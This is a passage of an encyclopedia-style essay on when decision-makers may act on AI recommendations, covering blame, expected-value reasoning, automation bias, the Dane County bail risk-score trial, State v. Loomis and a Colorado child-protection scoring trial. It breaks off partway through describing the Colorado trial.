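# Acting on an AI's recommendation: moral permissibility and the duties of those who decide

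## What it means to act on an AI recommendation

An output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a recommendation when it favours one option but formally leaves the choice to a person. It may be a score, a flag, a ranking or a piece of advice, as when a radiology program marks a scan as suspicious or a chatbot advises someone to turn down a job. The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to choose and the duty to answer for the choice. The decision-subject is the person whom the decision concerns, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the rules for its staff. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own career is both decision-maker and decision-subject. In a hospital or a court these are different people, so the decision-subject bears the consequences of the decision-maker's mistakes.

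The ethical question is when a decision-maker may act on an AI's recommendation. Philosophers approach it with ideas they first developed to think about human advisors, risk and blame.

### Four arrangements

Machines take over more of some decisions than of others, and a simple test sorts the possibilities: what happens if the person does nothing?

Sometimes the AI only informs. It transcribes an interview or measures a tumour, and a person must make any decision that follows. Sometimes it recommends, and a person still decides but starts from an option the AI has selected. The line between informing and recommending is not always clear. A risk score of eight out of ten is presented as an estimate, but if staff must open an investigation at seven under the deployer's rules, the score is effectively a recommendation. In other settings, the AI's decision takes effect unless someone objects.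 And sometimes the AI acts alone, and people can only set limits in advance and review the results afterwards.

Engineers usually treat these differences as a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each range from fully manual to fully automatic. At level 5 of their scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving from approval to veto is a change of kind. When approval is required, no decision is made without the person, whereas a person with a veto can redirect a process that runs without them.

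Someone who has to click "approve" on hundreds of cases a day may stop judging them, and Baum and Laux hold that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto can protect people better than that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how each kind of control can fail: approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, monitoring weakens as vigilance fades, and a review of overall performance comes too late for anyone already harmed.

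AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps, make it more likely that the AI will act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks them by the user's remaining role. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, while an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but an occasional look at the overall pattern is too coarse to protect, for example, one correspondent's confidence. They propose that the leader control the agent through rules written beforehand, including conditions under which it must stop and ask, and revise those rules after inspecting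 what it did.

A single machine can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for its driver to confirm a lane change, chooses a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. So one has to ask whether there is "a human in the loop" for each decision, because the question has no useful answer for the car as a whole.

### Permissibility, blame and outcome

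Whether an act was permissible, whether the agent was to blame, and whether the act turned out well are separate questions, though people tend to ask them together after a disaster. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, imagines a driver in a hurry who approaches a familiar junction in the middle of the night and considers speeding through it. A crash would probably kill someone. No car is coming, so speeding through does no harm, but this doesn't settle whether the driver was allowed to take the risk.

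An act is permissible, in the sense that matters for advice, if it is not wrong given what the agent knew or should have known. An agent is blameworthy if others would be justified in blaming them, which requires some control over the act and some access to the relevant facts. An agent may therefore deserve little blame for a wrong act, or deserve blame for a permissible one. Suppose a nurse, late in a double shift and with forty alerts in the past hour, approves a dose that the patient's chart shows to be unsafe. The act was wrong because the nurse should have seen the danger, but much of the blame may belong to whoever set that pace. Suppose instead that a caseworker believes a system's advice will hurt a client but follows it to avoid paperwork, and the evidence in fact supports the advice. The act was permissible, but some philosophers would still blame the caseworker for doing what the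 caseworker believed was wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether a bad outcome adds to blame. Suppose two doctors accept the same advice with the same carelessness and only one patient dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* summarise Michael Zimmerman's view that consequences add nothing to the blame a person already incurs by deciding wrongly. On that view, the two doctors are equally to blame, and an inquiry that considers only the death will treat one too harshly or the other too gently.

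### A doctor, three drugs and an AI advisor

The best choice given all the facts can differ from the best choice given the evidence. The standard illustration is Frank Jackson's 1991 example, which Mason quotes in full. Jill, a physician, must treat John's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which. If B is the cure, then B is best given all the facts, but Jill should surely still prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

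Objectivists, who hold that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, can reply that Jill acts wrongly but understandably. Mason sides with the prospectivists, who hold that the right act is the most reasonable choice given the evidence. Mason thinks moral principles apply to risk itself, and takes the near-universal agreement about what Jill should do to show this.

Advice poses a problem for this position. If a better-informed colleague tells Jill, "You should prescribe B!", the colleague seems to be telling her the truth about what she ought to do, and seems to have been able to do so all along. The philosopher Peter Graham used such cases to argue for objectivism. Mason replies that the colleague is actually reporting what the colleague's own evidence supports. Jill would ask what that evidence was, rather than contradict the colleague or simply obey.

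An AI advisor may give her no usable answer to that question, only the name of a drug and a record of past accuracy. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, denies that this alone makes the guidance inappropriate. A child who keeps away from the stove because a parent said so avoids burns without understanding heat, and most patients rely on their doctors in much the same way. This is deference, which means believing or doing something because an advisor says so rather than because one sees the reasons for it. (Preemption is a stronger doctrine, in which the advisor's verdict replaces one's own reasons altogether. Deference about moral questions raises doubts of its own.) But Ferreira assumes that the process works, and thinks we can tell whether it does only from its results. So whether the guidance is appropriate depends on how accurate the advisor is and how accurate it needs to be.

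Suppose that on some scale of value the safe drug is worth 80, a cure 100 and death 0. The AI names one of the two dangerous drugs as the cure and is right with probability *p*. The expected value of following it, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*,

which exceeds 80 only if *p* exceeds 0.8. These numbers are far too kind to the gamble, since they make John's death only four times as great a loss as the cure is a gain, each measured from the safe drug. Count death as minus 900 and the expected value becomes

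100 × *p* − 900 × (1 − *p*) = 1000*p* − 900,

which exceeds 80 only if *p* exceeds 0.98. An advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time was worth following on the first set of values and is not on the second, though nothing about the advisor has changed.

No fixed level of accuracy is enough to justify following an AI's recommendation, because the accuracy required depends on the options as much as the stakes. If drug A were unavailable and Jill had to give either B or C, any accuracy above 0.5 would be enough. Suppose instead that drug A is available and Jill could also order a blood test that identifies the cure but loses 5 points to delay and discomfort. The test would be worth 95, and following an advisor with an accuracy of 0.99 would be worth 90. Following the advisor would be better than giving the safe drug, but it would still be the wrong choice because the test is better.

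Estimating *p* is also difficult, because Jill needs the probability that the advice is right for John, and a published success rate is an average over other cases. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes an imaginary classifier that tells wolves from wolf-like dogs with a high reported success rate. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, so it detects snow. Its success rate is nearly worthless to someone using a photograph with grass in it to decide whether to take an animal home as a pet. Babushkina concludes that a responsible decision-maker is obliged to evaluate the reasons for believing an output before acting on it. A busy doctor may be unable to do this fully, and part of the burden must fall on the deployer, who can test the system on local patients.

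A non-consequentialist, who denies that the value of outcomes is all that counts, would object that the analysis so far has treated John only as a number. The textbook *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* explains that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when refusal means certain death, so at least in refusals the patient's choice takes priority over the patient's welfare. It would be wrong for Jill to give John the AI's drug without his consent even if *p* were 0.999. It is also not obvious that she, the hospital or the software company may decide on John's behalf that his death counts as minus 900 rather than minus 9,000. However, a patient's choice is not always decisive, since the same textbook denies patients a right to harmful or useless treatment.

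Rights also bear on who carries the risk and how the decision is made. Mason allows that where risks fall mainly on one person or group, it may be more appropriate to make the worst outcome as good as possible than to maximise the average. A person affected by a decision may also have a complaint, even when the decision was correct, if nobody considered their circumstances or would explain the reasons to them. The arithmetic is still needed, because someone who believes in rights must say how much risk of violating them is acceptable. Mason points out that a theory made up only of absolute duties has no second-best option for an agent who cannot tell which act would fulfil the duty.

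### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out. The control condition requires that the agent had an adequate degree of freedom in acting. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, concerns whether the agent was aware of what they were doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and, on some accounts, the alternatives.

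Both conditions can fail in people who work with AI. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) apply them to the supervision of AI systems, saying that a supervisor needs causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation and self-control. They argue that a supervisor lacks causal power when given only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A supervisor can also lack self-control if the job is too dull for any normal person to stay focused.

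*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how responsible people feel when an AI narrows their options. Its 274 participants watched a delivery drone run into ten critical situations and chose among six listed actions, of which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one open. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single open action felt less responsible than the rest, and also felt that they had known less and caused less. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The single-option group had also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, so the restriction that improved performance also left participants with no choice. The study measured whether participants felt responsible, not whether they were, and the participants were not drone supervisors.

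When people remain free to choose whether to follow advice, onlookers hold them mostly responsible for the choice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an advisor and a decision-maker who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where 50 meant equal responsibility and lower scores meant more for the decision-maker, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. The difference is small, and participants did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI.

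Ignorance excuses only if it is not the agent's fault. A doctor who throws away the notice that a system was never tested on children cannot plead ignorance. But there is serious dispute about when ignorance is blameworthy. Zimmerman and others argue that blame for ignorance must trace back to an earlier act that the agent knew to be wrong. If they are right, a doctor who never suspected that the notice mattered is blameless, and so are a great many careless users of AI. Their opponents say it is enough that the agent could and should have known. The second view fits ordinary practice better, and without it the duty to evaluate an output would bind only people who already suspected they had that duty.

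When a machine does harm and nobody meets the conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. But people can be responsible without being to blame. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sends out an AI agent must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes blame from a forward-looking use of the word "responsible". A hospital that is "responsible for" training its staff has a duty to train them, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

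### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should raise doubt. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The European Union's AI Act mentions the bias by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does too little to address design and context, which also cause the bias. For example, warning staff about the bias will not help much if they have thirty seconds for each case.

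Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that this tendency appears to grow when the stakes are high and the question is moral. It usually results in an unwarranted override, in which a person decides against a sound recommendation.

Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't reveal either error. A doctor who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may be checking each one and finding it sound, and a doctor who overrides a third of them may be right every time or merely stubborn. In Jill's case, with death valued at minus 900 and no test available, following an advisor that is 95 per cent accurate against the evidence she has would be automation bias. Refusing one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time for patients like John, when John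 has agreed to the risk, would look more like aversion.

Acting on an AI recommendation, or letting the system act, therefore raises three questions. Is it permissible to follow the recommendation, given the evidence, the stakes and the rights of the decision-subject? Does it improve the decision, compared with what people would have done without it? Who owes what to whom, before and after the decision?

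## A judge with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, most people arrested and jailed see a court commissioner within about two days, who decides on what terms they may go home to await trial. A signature bond requires only a promise to return to court. Cash bail requires a deposit, and an arrestee who cannot pay it stays in jail. The commissioner (called a "judge" in most of the research) is the decision-maker, and the arrestee, not yet convicted of the charge, is the decision-subject. A hearing typically lasts three to seven minutes (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

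### From nine factors to a recommendation

In 2017 the county began giving its commissioners the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. The PSA is a points table and does not use machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, note that most current risk tools come from this older statistical tradition.

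The nine factors are the arrestee's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to jail or prison. The formula does not use race or gender.

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for theft while another charge is pending. The arrestee has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. The published scoring rules produce two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The first score covers the risk of failing to appear in court. The pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and these 4 points of a possible 7 convert to a score of 4. The second score covers the risk of a new crime. Being under 23 adds 2 points,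 the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, and these 7 points of a possible 13 convert to a score of 5. The violence flag requires 4 points, and the arrestee has only 2, so it is not raised.

A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy, state law and available resources to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond. Greiner and colleagues explain that the scoring is the same everywhere, but the framework can differ between jurisdictions. Two counties could therefore give the 21-year-old the same risk scores but different recommendations.

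### Selective labels

A commissioner makes a false positive error by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative error by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or misses court. Only false negatives can be observed, because once the commissioner has required cash bail, nobody can see what the arrestee would have done without it.

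Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it when advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had approved. It could not safely use the records of similar-looking borrowers to stand in for refused applicants, because the officers may have noticed something that wasn't in the files.

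Dane County addressed the problem with an experiment, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Clerks issued the numbers in sequence, so chance in effect decided which cases came with a printout. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

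Chance makes the two groups alike on average, including in the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Every such person either gets a signature bond (a true negative) or must post cash bail (a false positive). The two shares add up to the same total in both groups, so if one rises the other must fall by the same amount:

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives).

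True negatives are observable. In the data of Imai and colleagues, 705 arrestees received signature bonds in cases without a printout. Of these, 211 committed a new crime (false negatives) and 494 did not (true negatives). With the printout, 705 again received signature bonds, of whom 202 committed a new crime and 503 did not. As a share of all cases, false negatives fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent and true negatives rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. False positives must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 points, although their starting level cannot be known. The total error rate was 1.7 points lower with the printout, but chance alone often produces a gap that large in groups of this size.

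### More agreement, no fewer mistakes

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioner's decision with the recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

| | Recommendation not shown (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
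| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The commissioner agreed with the tool in about three-quarters of cases with the printout (the right-hand column), but also in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation. The printout therefore accounts for only 5.6 points of the agreement, or about one case in eighteen. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that is the figure for those who did not see it.) Even with the printout, the commissioner gave a signature bond to almost half of the arrestees for whom the tool recommended cash.

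The decisions that changed were probably the close ones. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an assault on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment. Using advice to break a tie seems permissible if the advice is better than a coin toss.

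But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the decisions' error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also looked for the cases in which a printout would help most, and found it worth providing only for arrestees with high scores and the violence flag. That policy would have cut the error rate by only one percentage point.

They then asked how the tool's recommendations would have done without a commissioner. No group in the trial tested this, but the recommendation is known for every case, and it matters only where it differs from the commissioner's decision. The outcome is on record where the tool favoured cash and the commissioner gave a signature bond, but not where the tool would have released someone from whom the commissioner required cash, such as the 89 people in the table. Assuming first that all of those people would have offended,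 and then that none would, gives a range that must contain the true difference.

Across that range, the tool alone imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, with generally no clear difference in false negatives. Much of this is probably due to the county framework's threshold for recommending cash bail. The framework recommended cash in 36 per cent of the cases without a printout, and the commissioner required it in 25 per cent. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner when it received the same inputs, but this language model was already well behind the best systems when the results appeared in a journal. Its result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

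There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. One man, Commissioner Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so the trial mostly tested one judge's decisions. He told Greiner and colleagues that he had become better at guessing the scores when he had no printout, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Officials also mentioned the scores aloud in court, and an arrestee who heard "high risk" might conceivably act on it. That would violate the statistical method's assumption that the printout affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also caution, in the journal version of their paper, that they used interim data from about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

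The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reached much the same conclusion. The printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among arrestees who scored 5 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Yet 28 per cent of arrestees in the printout group committed a new crime, against 27 per cent in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

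Danser and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk arrestees very well, and bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If so, even a perfect forecast of who would offend could not have done much good. The usual way of counting errors would also be too generous to cash bail, since it treats bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person would have offended on cash bail too.

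Hanson thought the tool improved his decisions. He told the researchers, "It's the best tool I have," and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect. It is hard to blame him, since he never learned what the people he had kept in jail would have done. The county was in a better position to find out, and it had agreed to a proper test. But Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get the assessment from January 2020, years before the final results. No harm seems to have come of this, but a deployer that cannot yet tell whether a tool works should not let its staff assume that it does.

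### Predicting, beating the judge and helping the judge

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse when they argue about these tools: whether the tool predicts behaviour, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

Risk scores do predict reoffending, but imperfectly. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The share of correct predictions would be a poor measure, because if only 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts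 good behaviour is right 95 per cent of the time.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, offers the most hopeful evidence that a tool can outperform judges. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that cases were assigned at random to judges of differing leniency, so lenient judges had released many people of the kind that strict judges jailed. In the simulation, crime (mostly missed court dates) fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released risky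 people who faced minor charges.

This does not contradict the Dane County result. Kleinberg and colleagues had a more flexible model, could set its cut-off wherever it did the most good, and assumed that courts would carry out its decisions. Dane County used a points table and a cut-off that local officials had chosen, and the commissioner could disregard both. The simulation shows that judges' decisions could be improved, but not that judges who receive a score will make better ones.

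Whether an algorithm's advice helps depends largely on how well judges override it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that a minority of them did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges responded to aggravating circumstances and to violent charges that the score did not fully capture. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little. Judges cannot easily tell which group they are in. Selective labels hide a judge's false positives from the judge as well as from researchers, because when an override keeps someone in jail, no one sees how that person would have behaved if released. So a court that allows overrides ought to measure them and tell its judges how they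 are doing.

The order in which a judge reads things may matter too. In experiments with a legal setting, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people who received wrong AI advice judged more accurately if they had given their own verdict first. Hanson ordinarily read the printout alongside the charges and the police affidavit, but could just as easily have read it last.

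Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. That seems right for the tools they cover, but most of the studies are American and few concern modern machine learning.

### Judging one person by what others did

Suppose a much better tool existed, and forty of every hundred arrestees with the 21-year-old's scores went on to commit a new crime. The commissioner could not use the scores to tell those forty from the other sixty. May the commissioner require cash bail from the 21-year-old because of what others with the same scores have done?

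He could naturally complain that he is not those other people. Philosophers discuss a version of this complaint in the law of evidence. In an example that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson explained this by arguing that the figures have no suitable causal connection with anything he did. The testimony of a witness who saw him climb the fence would have such a connection.

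That explanation works for past acts but not for bail. The crime the commissioner fears has not happened, so it cannot have caused any evidence, whether from a formula or a face-to-face interview. If Thomson's requirement applied here, it would rule out every decision that depends on a forecast. Some people would welcome that, but it is an argument against preventive detention in general rather than against scores in particular.

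A better version of the complaint is about agency. The 21-year-old can decide to come back to court, and a commissioner who treats his future as settled by a table seems to deny that. On this view, the source of the evidence matters. Most of the PSA's factors record things the arrestee did, or that a court found he did, but age and unproven pending charges do not. The questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, also includes questions about other people, such as whether a parent was ever in jail and how many friends have been arrested. It is harder to justify holding those facts against a person, even if they improve the forecast.

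The standard reply is that unaided judges generalise too. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual judgement is full of unwritten generalisations. A commissioner who worries because an arrestee has no job and no family nearby relies on a belief about how people in that position tend to behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants, even though judges say they weigh many things. The PSA's generalisations are at least stated openly and applied the same way to everyone.

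This reply refutes the idea that scores are uniquely impersonal, but it doesn't show that a judge may rely on the score alone. The formula gives the 21-year-old two points for his missed court date even if he was in hospital that day. A commissioner can ask why he missed it and disregard the points. The defendant is therefore owed a decision-maker who is willing to hear why he differs from others with his score and who has the power to act on it. Hearings of a few minutes leave little time for this. Greiner and colleagues found that both lawyers usually got the printout only minutes before the session began, so the defence had almost no time to prepare a response.

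Whether the measure prevents or punishes also matters. A court that detains someone before trial because of a risk need not claim that he deserves it, but it owes him the lightest measure that will control the risk, as with a traveller in quarantine. A sentence, however, is supposed to be deserved. If two people with the same record commit the same crime and one gets an extra year because people his age reoffend more, he is being punished partly for other people's crimes.

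### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a risk score at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a year before the Dane County trial began. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

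Loomis argued that the score denied him an individual sentence because it drew on group data, that it took account of gender, and that he could not challenge its accuracy because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, but it limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison or what conditions of supervision to set, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

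The court also required a written warning to the judge in any sentencing report that contains the scores. The warning must state that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors, that the scores come from group data and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals, and that no study had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population. It must also state that some studies had raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

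The compromise is uneasy because the score adds nothing if the other reasons support the sentence by themselves, and if it does add something, some people will get a different sentence because of it. The distinction between keeping low-risk offenders out of prison and sending high-risk offenders in is also less clear than it looks, since a borderline offender who scores badly loses the chance of avoiding prison that a better score would have given him. Warnings alone are unlikely to fix this. A judge who is told that a score cannot identify high-risk individuals, and then that this individual is high-risk, is not told how to combine the two statements.

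The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the public records and his own questionnaire answers. This let him correct a wrong input, but not argue that the formula gave too much weight to a correct one, which may be the more important complaint. Prediction doesn't require a secret formula either. The PSA's points are public, and a defence lawyer can add them up on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest a fairly simple additive formula. A court choosing between an open tool and a secret one of similar accuracy has no good reason to pick the secret one.

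### Where to set the threshold

A score can at most give the probability that someone will offend. To act on it, someone must decide how high is too high, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Count a crime that bail would have prevented as a loss of 1, and unnecessary cash bail as a loss of *c*. If the probability of a crime is *r*, a signature bond has an expected loss of *r* and cash bail an expected loss of *c* × (1 − *r*). Cash bail is the better choice only if

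*r* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should require cash above a risk of 50 per cent. If unnecessary bail is only a quarter as bad as a crime, the threshold drops to 20 per cent, and if it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. More data would improve the estimate of *r* but would not determine the value of *c*.

The trial results depend on the same number. Using new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner clearly did better than the tool alone if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a missed crime. Below that the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the tool at any value they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Imai and colleagues likewise judged the recommendations too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing crimes and missed hearings.

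The formula also assumes that cash bail prevents the crime. If Danser and colleagues are right that bail changes the behaviour of one arrestee in twenty, requiring it from everyone would needlessly burden nineteen people for each offence or missed hearing it prevented. A score could improve on that ratio by identifying the people whose behaviour bail would change, but the PSA estimates who is likely to offend, whether or not bail would stop them.

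Choosing which risk to measure also involves a judgement. When the trial began, Wisconsin law allowed courts to set bail no higher than was needed to make the defendant return to court. The county's recommendation also reflected the risk of new crime. An arrestee who had never missed a court date might therefore receive a recommendation of cash bail because of a risk that the law did not accept as a basis for the amount.

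Thresholds also affect groups differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of the rest. In the first group, 50 people have the label. Of the 60 people in that group who will not reoffend, 20 are labelled high-risk, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In the second group, only 25 people have the label. Of the 70 who will not reoffend, 10 are labelled high-risk, a rate of 14 per cent. When the underlying reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise both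 the false positive rate and the chance that a person labelled high-risk will reoffend, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

Unnecessary bail harms arrestees and their families, while a missed crime harms its victim. A crime by someone on a signature bond may reach the newspapers, but a needless week in jail leaves no trace in the data. An elected official who sets the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too low. This is a reason for a legislature or a county to state openly how it weighs the two mistakes, and to let arrestees' representatives argue about it.

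Hanson gave the county's framework less attention than the scores because he suspected that its recommendations came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. He was probably right, but no amount of evidence could have replaced that debate, and a commissioner who disregards its result has to choose his own threshold.

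## A child-protection team with a score for each family

Researchers who gave a Wisconsin judge a risk score saw no clear improvement in his decisions. In a similar trial in Colorado, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when child-protection workers could look up a score, although the workers did not simply follow it.

Grimon and Mills ran the trial described in *Better Together?* (2026) in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. The team spends about 20 minutes on each report, comparing the caller's account with any records on the family, and must decide unanimously. It investigates about 30 per cent of reports. If the team closes a report without investigating, the family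 often never learns of it.

Wrongly closing a report may leave a child with someone who hurts them, and an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and even traumatic. Both the child and the parents are decision-subjects, and their interests may conflict.

### What the score predicts

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. At a score of 1 the likelihood is under 0.5 per cent, at 15 it is 14 per cent and at 20 it is 48 per cent. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. Its AUC is 0.76, slightly higher than the bail tools'.

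Most of the score's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with the agency. The inputs leave out race, ethnicity and disability. They also leave out the new allegation, so a child gets the same score whether a teacher has just reported a burn or a missing lunch.

No score on the Colorado tool required the team to investigate, so the score was closer to information than to a recommendation. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a similar tool since August 2016, a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a report if a child's score for removal was 18 or more.

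### The Colorado trial

From November 2020 to March 2022, each newly reported household was randomly assigned to have its scores shown to the team or hidden. When the scores were hidden, the team's discussion went on as usual. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

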